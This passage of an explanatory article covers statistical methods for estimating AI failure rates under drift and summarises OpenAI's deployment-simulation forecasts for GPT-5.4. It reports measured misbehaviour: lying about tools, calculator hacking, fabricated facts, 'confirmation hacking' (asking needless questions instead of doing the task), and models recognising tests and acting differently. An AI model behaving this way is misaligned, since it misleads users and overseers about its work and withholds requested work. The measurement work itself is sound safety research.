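To sketch the proof of the oracle inequality, assume that every window's average lies within φ(k) + ψ̂(k) of today's rate, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2tδ′. Two averages can differ only because of noise and drift, so subtracting the allowances for noise leaves a difference of at most φ(k) + φ(i). A shorter window i never has a larger φ than window k, so φ̂(k) is at most 2φ(k).

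Now write k̂ for the window that the rule chose, and compare it with any other window k.

- Suppose k is longer. The drift in the chosen window is then at most φ(k), because φ can only grow with length. Its variance proxy is at most its total score, which in turn is at most the score of k. The error is therefore at most φ(k) + φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k), which is no more than 3φ(k) + ψ̂(k).
- Suppose k is shorter. By the definition of the bias proxy, the averages of the two windows differ by at most φ̂(k̂) + ψ̂(k̂) + ψ̂(k). The average over k lies within φ(k) + ψ̂(k) of today's rate. Adding these up, and again replacing the score of k̂ with the score of k, gives at most 3φ(k) + 3ψ̂(k).

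In both cases the error is at most three times φ(k) + ψ̂(k). This holds for every k, including the best one, which is the simplest form of the oracle inequality. In the example, the three-month window has no drift and a variance proxy of 1.06 points, so the error is at most about 3.2 points unless the developer was unlucky with the sample.

The published theorem replaces ψ̂ with the true ψ, which introduces logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues give the exact constants in an appendix. For twelve periods and δ = 0.05, the drift part is multiplied by about 24. So the theorem is good evidence that the error scales in the right way, but it won't give a usable number for a safety report.

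### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a candidate model fails less often than the one it would replace. Han and colleagues apply their rule to the difference between the two models' results on each case, rather than estimating each failure rate with its own best window and subtracting. They prove that the extra error from picking the worse model is never more than the error in the estimated difference.

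The difference between two models' failure rates may drift much less than either rate. Suppose users send harder prompts each month, so that model A's failure rate goes from 4% to 6% to 8% and model B's from 3% to 5% to 7%. Estimating either current rate requires a short window, but the gap has stayed at one percentage point, so a three-month window works well for estimating it. Choosing a separate window for each model can reverse their ranking. If the rule chose three months for A and one month for B, the estimates would be 6% and 7%, and A would look better although it was worse every month.

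Subtracting case by case also removes noise, provided that both models answer the same prompts. In the latest month, A failed on 8% of prompts and B on 7%. If A fails wherever B does, the models differ on only 1% of prompts, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.10. If their failures were unrelated, it would be 0.37, and the developer would need about 14 times as much data for the same precision. Replaying the same recorded conversations through both models gives paired results of this kind.

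To choose among more than two models, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament. They pair up the models, keep the winner of each pair and repeat until one is left. With m models, this takes m − 1 comparisons.

### Tests on paper topics and house prices

Han and colleagues tested the tournament on two real datasets. They checked whether the rule picks a good model out of several, which is related to but different from estimating a single model's failure rate.

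The first data set covers 118,883 machine-learning papers posted on arXiv, a website for research papers, over 200 weeks from March 2020. The task was to estimate the current share of deep-learning papers, meaning those with a word such as "deep" or "neural" in the abstract. This share drifted slowly. The candidate models were simple averages over the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 weeks, calculated from 15 papers a week. Another five papers a week were used to choose among them.

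The other set covers 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, during which prices changed abruptly. The candidates were ten price-prediction models, made by combining each of two learning algorithms with five lengths of training data. Both experiments compared the adaptive rule with fixed validation windows, which always use the same number of past periods to judge the candidates. Lower figures are better.

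| Validation window | Paper topics: squared error (thousandths) | Dubai housing: squared error of log price |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive rule came close to the best fixed window on both data sets but beat it on neither. Its typical error on the paper topics was about 4.9 percentage points, against 4.1 for the best fixed window and 8.2 for the worst. The main reason to use the rule is that it protects against a bad choice of window. The best fixed window was 64 weeks for the papers and 4 months for the apartments, so someone who had settled on 64 periods from the first data set would have done 28% worse than the adaptive rule on the second.

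But in the same table, a fixed window of 16 periods did exactly as well as the adaptive method on both data sets. Nobody could have known in advance that 16 would work well, and two data sets are limited evidence, but a mid-length fixed window may be hard to beat when drift is moderate. Zhang and colleagues still set the window of their risk monitor by hand. They tried several lengths, found that short windows suited abrupt changes and long ones suited gradual changes, and chose 60 because it handled both reasonably well.

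The adaptive rule did beat every fixed window in one simulation when there was little noise. The true average in that simulation made large jumps, then oscillated, then stayed still, and finally drifted at random. No single window length suits all four stretches, so one would expect adaptation to help most here.

### A shortcut that is dangerous for rare failures

In all these experiments, Han and colleagues set M to 0 and δ′ to 0.1 "for simplicity". The theorem requires M to be the real range of the losses and δ′ to shrink as the number of periods grows, so the oracle inequality does not apply to the version they tested.

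The shortcut often helps. In the twelve-month example above, it roughly halves the allowances for noise, and the rule then correctly picks three months. The theoretical settings require a larger difference before the rule declares a disagreement, which is why it included the stale month.

For a rare failure, though, setting M to 0 can ruin the estimate. If the latest month contains no failures, its standard deviation is zero. Without the M term, its variance proxy and bias proxy are zero too. Their total is then the lowest possible score, so the rule may choose that month and give a failure rate of exactly zero. A failure that occurs 35 times in 100,000 responses has about a 17% chance of not appearing in a month's batch of 5,000. With M = 1, that month would have a variance proxy of about 0.39 points, or 390 per 100,000, which strongly favors a longer window. Evaluators of rare failures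 should keep the M term, even if it makes the rule slower to drop old data.

The constants matter in simulations too. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, ran both methods with the theoretically recommended constants on two artificial signals of 500 points each. On a smooth signal that oscillates at a changing speed, the doubling method had a mean squared error of about 0.51, which hardly changed when the noise was five times larger. Nearly all of the error must therefore have been drift error, which is expected because the test almost never fails on so few observations. The rule that scores every window did somewhat better, with an error of 0.38 to 0.41.

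Baby and colleagues' own method reached 0.02 to 0.13 on that signal. It uses wavelets, which split a sequence into changes at different time scales. The simplest kind, Haar wavelets, compares the averages of neighboring stretches, much as the doubling method does. But where the doubling method stops at the first disagreement, the wavelet method sets small differences to zero as probable noise, keeps the large ones, and builds its estimate of the present from what is left. With Haar wavelets, it has nearly the same guarantee as Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm.

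Its advantage depends on the data. On a signal that jumped between 0 and 1, all the methods did about equally well. On the Dubai sales, the Haar version beat the adaptive window when only 1% of the data were available for validation (0.072 against 0.079), but did slightly worse when 5% were (0.074 against 0.072). It never selects a window, so a developer can use it to estimate the current failure rate but not to decide how far back the evaluation should reach.

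### Prediction intervals

Some evaluations need a range as well as an average. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) extends the rolling window to prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true outcome a set share of the time, such as 90%. The usual method is to find the distance that 90% of past errors stayed within, then put that distance on either side of each new prediction. If errors have recently grown, old data make the interval too narrow.

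The adaptive version computes this distance for each window and checks it against every shorter window. If the distance from the last 64 weeks covers only 80% of the misses in the last 4 weeks, and noise can't explain the shortfall, the longer window has a bias. As before, the method then adds an allowance for noise and picks the window with the lowest total. The guarantee has the same form, but the error is now the difference between actual and intended coverage.

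On weekly Dubai sales, as with the averages, the adaptive rule did almost as well as the best fixed window. Its intervals missed the 90% target by 3.1 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the prediction model. The best fixed window, 16 weeks, missed by about 3.0 points, and using all past data missed by 3.6 to 6.2. Han and colleagues again changed the constants for the experiments because the theoretical ones were too large.

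A safety evaluator could use such intervals for a graded score, such as how harmful a response is on a scale from 0 to 100. They add little when the outcome is only "failure" or "no failure", because an interval around a single 0 or 1 provides almost no information.

### The next period and the seasons

Both oracle inequalities concern the present distribution. A developer who tests a model in November and releases it in December wants to know December's failure rate, but no choice of window can reveal a change that hasn't happened yet. If the rate moves by at most D per step, the error can grow by up to D for each step between the test and the period of interest. These methods are designed for cases where D is unknown, so the developer can't calculate that limit.

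*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* does aim to perform well in the next period. Its method picks the largest window that has not performed significantly worse than any shorter one. In its hospital example, planning nurse shifts with data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using only the previous week's data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) has since applied the same principle to financial risk. However, the method still chooses its window from past data alone, and its guarantee covers the total loss over many periods, including the extra loss each time something changes unexpectedly.

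Saying more about the next period requires an assumption about how the drift behaves. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the drift is random once its predictable part is removed, and that the similarity between two periods depends only on the time between them. Its method weights past periods, choosing the weights that would have best predicted each later period from the ones before it. Depending on the data, the result can be close to pooling all periods, using only the latest one, or giving older periods less weight. Weights learned from the past may mislead if the drift stops following its old pattern, for instance because the developer has launched a new product.

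Han and colleagues leave seasonality and trends to future work. In their prediction-interval paper, they add that a method that uses these patterns would also need protection against getting them wrong. Jeong and colleagues expect the user to remove seasonal effects before calculating the weights. That takes several years of data, which a chatbot launched last autumn does not have.

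## A worked example: how much data a rare failure needs

Suppose a developer grades 10,000 chatbot responses a day for one kind of failure, and the failure rate jumps overnight from 11 to 35 per 100,000. These rates are close to those that Williams and colleagues measured for calculator hacking in two successive models. The developer sees an average of about 1.1 failures a day before the jump and 3.5 after it. By chance, about one day in ten before the jump has three or more failures, and about one day in seven after it has one or none, so no single day's count can show whether the failure rate has changed.

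The calculations assume independent responses, a perfect grader and observed rates that match the true ones. With real data, ADWIN has only about an even chance of reacting at the sample sizes given below, because noise is about as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it.

### The jump under each method

If ADWIN compares older and newer parts of equal size with δ = 0.05, the variance-based threshold requires about 450,000 responses in each part, or 45 days of grading, to detect a gap of 24 per 100,000. If the developer already has a year of stable data, the wait after the jump falls to about 18 days. Common software versions of ADWIN test fewer splits and divide δ by ln n instead of n, which reduces the requirement to about 160,000 responses in each part, while the rigorous threshold requires about 430 million.

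Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling method does far worse. The two averages it compares can differ by at most half the jump, or 12 per 100,000. With the worst-case constants (1/2 and 1/√2), the stopping threshold 4S(r) doesn't fall that low until r is about 21 billion. The method tries only powers of two, so it could stop no earlier than r = 2³⁵, about 34 billion.

| Method | Graded responses needed after the jump | Time at 10,000 a day |
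|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, variance-based threshold | 450,000 | 45 days |
| ADWIN, rigorous threshold | 430 million | 119 years |
| Doubling, worst-case constants | 34 billion | 9,400 years |

The adaptive rolling window of Han and colleagues scores each window by adding an allowance for noise to any drift the method detects. Suppose there are 30 daily batches on file, the overall error level is 0.1, M = 1, and the jump happened ten days ago. For a window of n responses, the range term in the allowance for noise is 8 ln(1,800)/(3(n − 1)), or about 20/n, which equals the failure rate if 20 of those responses were failures. This term alone is larger than the new failure rate until the window holds about 57,000 responses, or nearly six days of grading.

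The last ten days average 35 per 100,000 and all 30 days average 19. The gap is 16, but the allowances for noise are 43 for the shorter window and 16 for the longer one, so the rule detects no drift. It keeps all 30 days and gives an estimate of 19, little more than half the current rate. Someone who knew the date of the jump would average the last ten days and get 35, with a standard error of about 6. Even with 100,000 graded responses a day, the rule would keep 23 days and estimate about 21.

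A much simpler check does better here. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest tracks how often users see content that breaks its rules. To compare one seven-day average with another, they use

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2/7) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of one day's estimate. A change of this size has an 80% chance of detection in a test at the 5% level. In the example, σ is about 15 per 100,000 and the smallest detectable change about 23, so comparing the week after the jump with the week before it would usually reveal the rise.

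The weekly check is quicker because it makes one planned comparison, while ADWIN has to limit false alarms across every possible split. But a developer who runs the weekly check every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, and the check can miss a slow rise if each week's change is small. Dobi and colleagues also call the formula a best case, because real daily figures are often correlated.

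### Why the variance matters so much

ADWIN's rigorous threshold needs almost 1,000 times as much data as its variance-based one. The rigorous threshold allows for the worst case, a standard deviation of 0.5 per response. The actual standard deviation is about 0.015 at a failure rate of 23 per 100,000, the average of the two rates in the example. The sample size needed to detect a given gap grows with the square of the standard deviation, and (0.5/0.015)² is about 1,100.

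The rarer the failure, the more extra data a worst-case threshold needs. To detect a doubling of the failure rate p, it needs a sample proportional to 1/p², while a threshold that uses the variance needs one proportional to 1/p. If a failure becomes ten times rarer, the first sample must be a hundred times larger and the second only ten times larger. Worst-case bounds are still mathematically valid for rare failures, but they need too much data to be practical.

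It is easier to plan around the number of failures than the number of responses. If a sample contains K failures, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√K. Twenty-five failures therefore give a relative standard error of about 20%, whether they come from 70,000 responses or 250 million.

| Failure rate | Responses for 25 expected failures | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
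| 35 per 100,000 | 71,000 | 7 days |
| 11 per 100,000 | 227,000 | 23 days |
| 1 per 100,000 | 2.5 million | 250 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 million | 68 years |

### The best window when the rate drifts steadily

Now suppose the failure rate p changes steadily, by a fraction g of itself each day, and the developer grades n responses a day. A window of k days holds about npk failures, so its relative statistical error is about 1/√(npk). The responses in it are about k/2 days old on average, so the relative drift error is about gk/2. The total is

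gk/2 + 1/√(npk).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best window,

k = (1/(npg²))^(1/3),

at which the total is 1.5 × (g/(np))^(1/3). With p = 20 per 100,000, g = 5% and n = 10,000, the developer expects two failures a day and the best window is about six days.

| Failure rate per 100,000 | Drift per day | Best window | Failures in the window | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
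| 200 | 5% | 2.7 days | 54 | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 5.8 days | 12 | 44% |
| 2 | 5% | 12.6 days | 2.5 | 94% |
| 20 | 1% | 17.1 days | 34 | 26% |
| 2 | 1% | 36.8 days | 7 | 55% |

A failure ten times rarer needs a window about 2.2 times longer (the cube root of ten), and even with the best window, the estimate of its rate has a relative error 2.2 times larger. At 2 per 100,000 and 5% drift a day, the estimate is nearly useless whatever window the developer chooses. Grading ten times as many responses would bring the error back to 44%.

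If the failure rate is 20 per 100,000 and drifts by 5% a day, it moves by 1 per 100,000 each day. With 10,000 responses a day, the worst-case formula for known drift gives a window of about 63 days, which is more than ten times too long because the formula assumes far more noise than there is. The average response in that window would be a month old, and the drift error would be larger than the failure rate. Overstating the noise is therefore not cautious when the failure is rare, because it leads the developer to use stale data.

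### When grading is scarce and traffic is not

In the example so far, a longer window has contained more graded responses. This holds for a monitor that grades responses as they arrive, because the old grades are already on file. It also holds when traffic is scarce, as it may be for a small product, a minority language or a newly launched tool.

When a developer instead replays old conversations through a candidate model, the model has to write a new response to each one and the grader has to label it, so a conversation from March takes as much work to use as one from yesterday. If the chatbot has millions of conversations a day and the budget covers 100,000 gradings, yesterday's conversations are more than enough. The statistical error is about √(p/N) for N graded responses, whichever days the conversations come from. Using older conversations doesn't reduce this error and may add drift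 error.

The reason to use a longer window, then, must be that it covers periods with different failure rates. Suppose a failure occurs at a rate of 10 per 100,000 on weekdays and 45 at weekends, with equal traffic every day. The weekly average is 20. A sample drawn entirely from Tuesday would give 10, and a larger Tuesday sample would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Spreading the same number of gradings evenly over a full week removes this bias.

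Irregular fluctuations have a similar effect. Suppose each day's failure rate differs from the underlying rate by a random amount, with a relative standard deviation s. If the developer spreads N gradings evenly over k days, the mean squared relative error is about

1/(Np) + s²/k + (gk/2)².

With N = 100,000, p = 20 per 100,000, s = 50% and no drift, sampling a single day gives an error of about 55%, while sampling seven days gives 29%. With drift, the best window is k = (2s²/g²)^(1/3), which is about 6 days for g = 5% and 17 for g = 1%. Neither N nor p appears in this formula, so when grading is the only constraint, a rarer failure is no reason to reach further back. The best window depends on how much the days differ from each other (s) and how fast the underlying rate drifts (g).

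A longer window also takes in unusual prompts, such as questions about tax returns or an election. The wording of a prompt can also affect how likely a model is to fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A window that misses such a wording could make the failure look almost impossible. But a larger sample of recent conversations can also add variety, so a long window helps only with inputs that recent traffic lacks.

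### Failures too rare to see

Estimating the rate of a known failure is different from discovering a new one. Before examining traffic from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues set a criterion for which new kinds of failure their audit could rule out. They assumed the audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any kind with a rate above the detection threshold would appear fewer than ten times. Dividing that 5% among ten kinds allows a 0.5% chance for each.

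With about 700,000 responses, the threshold is 2.86 per 100,000. A failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average. The rule sets this average above ten because a failure expected to appear ten times has only about a 54% chance of appearing at least ten times. The threshold is roughly 20 divided by the number of responses, so halving it takes twice as many responses. At 10,000 responses a day, collecting 700,000 takes 70 days.

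The assumption that the audit never misses a failure that appears ten times is strong. The evidence for it is one retrospective success with calculator hacking, a relatively common failure. An audit that needed 30 appearances would have a higher threshold.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a uniform sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing a case, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 30 million. Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. If a developer finds no failures in N conversations, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N, so finding none in a million only shows that the rate is probably below 3 per million.

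The grader sets another limit, and no amount of data removes it. If the grader catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good responses, the measured rate is

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose r = 90% and f = 0.1%. False alarms add about 100 per 100,000 to the measured rate, so a true rise from 11 to 35 per 100,000 looks like a rise from 110 to 131. The developer would see an increase of about 20% when the failure rate had tripled. When f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula, p = (measured rate − f)/(r − f). To use it, the developer needs a very precise estimate of f. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 100 per 100,000 to within 10 per 100,000 takes about 100,000 good responses with trustworthy labels.

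### Sampling the risky part of the traffic

A developer can sample more heavily from the conversations most likely to contain failures instead of lengthening the window. Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups, samples some more heavily than others, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of all traffic. Importance sampling gives each conversation its own probability of selection and weights the result to correct for how much more or less likely that conversation was to be selected than in an ordinary random sample.

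Suppose a cheap classifier flags 1% of traffic, and that 1% contains 80% of the failures. At an overall rate of 35 per 100,000, the failure rate is 2.8% in the flagged group and about 7 per 100,000 in the unflagged group. With 10,000 gradings, a uniform sample has a relative standard error of 53%. The best split, with about 1,650 gradings from the flagged group and the others from the unflagged group, reduces it to 28%. Uniform sampling would need 3.5 times as many gradings to match that. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the classifier misses. If it caught 99% of the failures, uniform sampling would need about 26 times as many gradings to match the best split.

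Pinterest uses this approach every day. Dobi and colleagues sample content in proportion to its number of views times a risk score, and find 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as they would by sampling on views alone. The gain in precision is smaller. In a simulation, moderate weighting narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, as much as collecting about 3.4 times as many labels would. Much heavier weighting made the interval 2.9 times wider than moderate weighting did, because a few cases with very large weights dominated the estimate.

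Weakening the simulated risk score widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate almost unbiased. The developer knows every case's selection probability, so a score outdated by drift wastes gradings without distorting the result. This holds only if every case keeps some chance of selection, including those the score rates as harmless.

The benefit varies a lot in practice. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two techniques to estimate classifiers' error rates on six datasets. With 100 labels on handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, the combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On breast-cancer data, it was 1.65 times as efficient, while importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

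A failure can also be rare because a model occasionally gives a bad answer to an ordinary-looking prompt. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely words. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To measure such small probabilities efficiently, they alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sample answers from this unsafe version, then weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often as the original therefore counts one hundredth as much. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from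 500 samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, and it measures risk only for the prompts supplied, so it cannot find a dangerous prompt outside the window.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They estimate the probability that the model's answer to each query shows the unwanted behaviour, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities. On this curve, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

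Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the probability is about one in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, Jones and colleagues came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. That is precise enough to warn of a danger but not to distinguish 11 per 100,000 from 35. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they extrapolate to larger samples but don't account for drift.

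Evaluators can avoid the need for traffic by generating their own prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a fixed mathematical distribution and approach a rare event in stages. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produced the most severe responses and search near them for prompts that produce worse ones. If they keep the top tenth each time, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough.

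The staged search needs a graded measure of severity, such as the length of a runaway response, because a score of 0 or 1 doesn't show which responses are closer to failure. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but a developer still needs real traffic to estimate a failure rate per 100,000 real responses.

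## OpenAI's simulated deployments and the choice of traffic window

To forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues replayed users' conversations with the previous model, a method they call deployment simulation. They used a long window of traffic and later found signs that a more recent window would have been better.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has four steps:

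1. Pick user messages at random from conversations with the deployed model, and replay each conversation up to that message with the candidate model, in an environment as close to the live product as possible.
2. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
3. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of failure, and use the failure rate among the simulated responses as the forecast.
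4. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's live responses and compare.

The simulation covers a single response, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted and what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as calculator hacking or "lying about tools", where the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. A GPT-5 model graded the answers, and for the deception categories it could also read the candidate model's written reasoning.

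Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize a test and change its behavior in response. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The measured rates therefore cover only part of how people use the models. They leave out, for example, a law firm that reviews contracts with ChatGPT Enterprise and someone who opens a Temporary Chat before asking for something forbidden. The filter can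 also cause drift. If a privacy update changes who shares their data, the mix of sampled conversations changes even when users as a whole behave as before.

### Which weeks the conversations came from

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, all of them the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Dates of the sampled conversations | Length | Conversations |
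|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 97 days | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 28 days | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 52 days | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 15 days | 700,000 |

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The main test was GPT-5.4, whose failure rates the researchers forecast from GPT-5.2 conversations and then measured from day 7 to day 21 after the release. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, improved the simulation, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was therefore blind to the results, although the model was already in use. (They describe the March registration as earlier than the release, but OpenAI published the model's system card, its safety report, on 5 March. The discrepancy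 matters little because the main results use the April forecasts.)

So OpenAI used conversations from 11 December to 31 January to predict failure rates for 12 to 26 March. If traffic was even within each period, the average gap was about ten weeks. The newest conversation in the sample was from 40 days before the forecast period began. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reported an early version of the forecast, called the GPT-5.2 traffic recent but warned of drift in what users send and in OpenAI's own processing and grading.

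### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from "Challenging Prompts", an OpenAI test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other, the previous-rate baseline, is a persistence forecast. It requires no simulation because it assumes that each failure will be as common with the new model as with the last one.

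The simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a failure covered by the challenging prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where they found no failures in any model and so gave no prediction of direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7, but this is a very small sample. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least this size.

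Predicting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come out as about 15 or 6.7. It adds that the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses, were:

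| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

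The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which the previous-rate baseline could not have done. But it predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and instead it tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

Over all 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are a hundred times more common than others whichever model is running, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, and both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5. The simulation was off by more than a factor of two in five categories and the baseline in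 seven, but the baseline's worst error was a factor of 5. All five of the simulation's large errors were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

The registered statistical test found no overall gain over the previous-rate baseline either (p = 0.66). The test scores each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the observed number of failures, which gives common failures more weight. The simulation did much worse than the baseline on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and much better on lying about tools, and the differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. The result is also fragile, since the p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7. The error had made the baseline look worse than it was.

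The simulation scored better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The test reverses the signs of the nine category differences in all 512 possible combinations, and 24 of these favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did. Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmatory, because they found and fixed an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The fix made those forecasts stronger, which reduced the simulation's advantage and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. For the original March forecasts, the p-value was 0.13.

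The challenging prompts were also harder to forecast from, because they yield a score on a hard test rather than a rate in ordinary use. The researchers had to convert scores into rates by fitting a separate line for each category to just three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 made no errors on the test, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

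Among failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat the previous-rate baseline in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 for the rest. The first result favors the simulation because it includes only cases where a forecast of no change is sure to be wrong, and nobody knows before a release which failures those will be. The simulation is better read as a warning signal to use alongside the previous rate. When the two roughly agree, the previous rate is at least as good an estimate, but a large predicted change gives the developer a reason to look closer.

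### Where the error came from

A forecast can fail because the conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated environment differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Those conversations are the right ones by construction, so any gap between the replayed and live rates must come from the environment (or from chance). The ratios multiply:

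forecast/actual = (rate on GPT-5.2 conversations/rate on GPT-5.4 conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4 conversations/actual rate).

GPT-5.4 writes all the responses, and the first two rates in the formula are both simulated. The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment mismatch. These effects can partly cancel, so a small total error doesn't prove that both are small.

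The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and live environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5). Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, which a slightly different set-up could easily alter. The researchers suspect that the main cause was that the simulation used different software from the live system to generate responses, and say that they have since fixed this.

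The split limits how much a better choice of window could improve the forecasts. Neither a longer nor a shorter window would have corrected the calculator-hacking forecast. Even the factor of 2.5 may overstate the possible improvement, because part of it could come from the earlier replies in the conversations, which the old model wrote no matter how recent the window is.

The two kinds of error are partly connected, however. If a model searches the web during a replay, it may get today's results for a question from three months ago. Files and code change too. Older conversations may therefore be harder to replay faithfully. This is another argument for a recent window, and it is stronger for agents that use many tools than for plain chat.

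Williams and colleagues tested a remedy on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They had another model imitate the tools' responses instead of giving the candidate model access to live systems. The imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has kept using such simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

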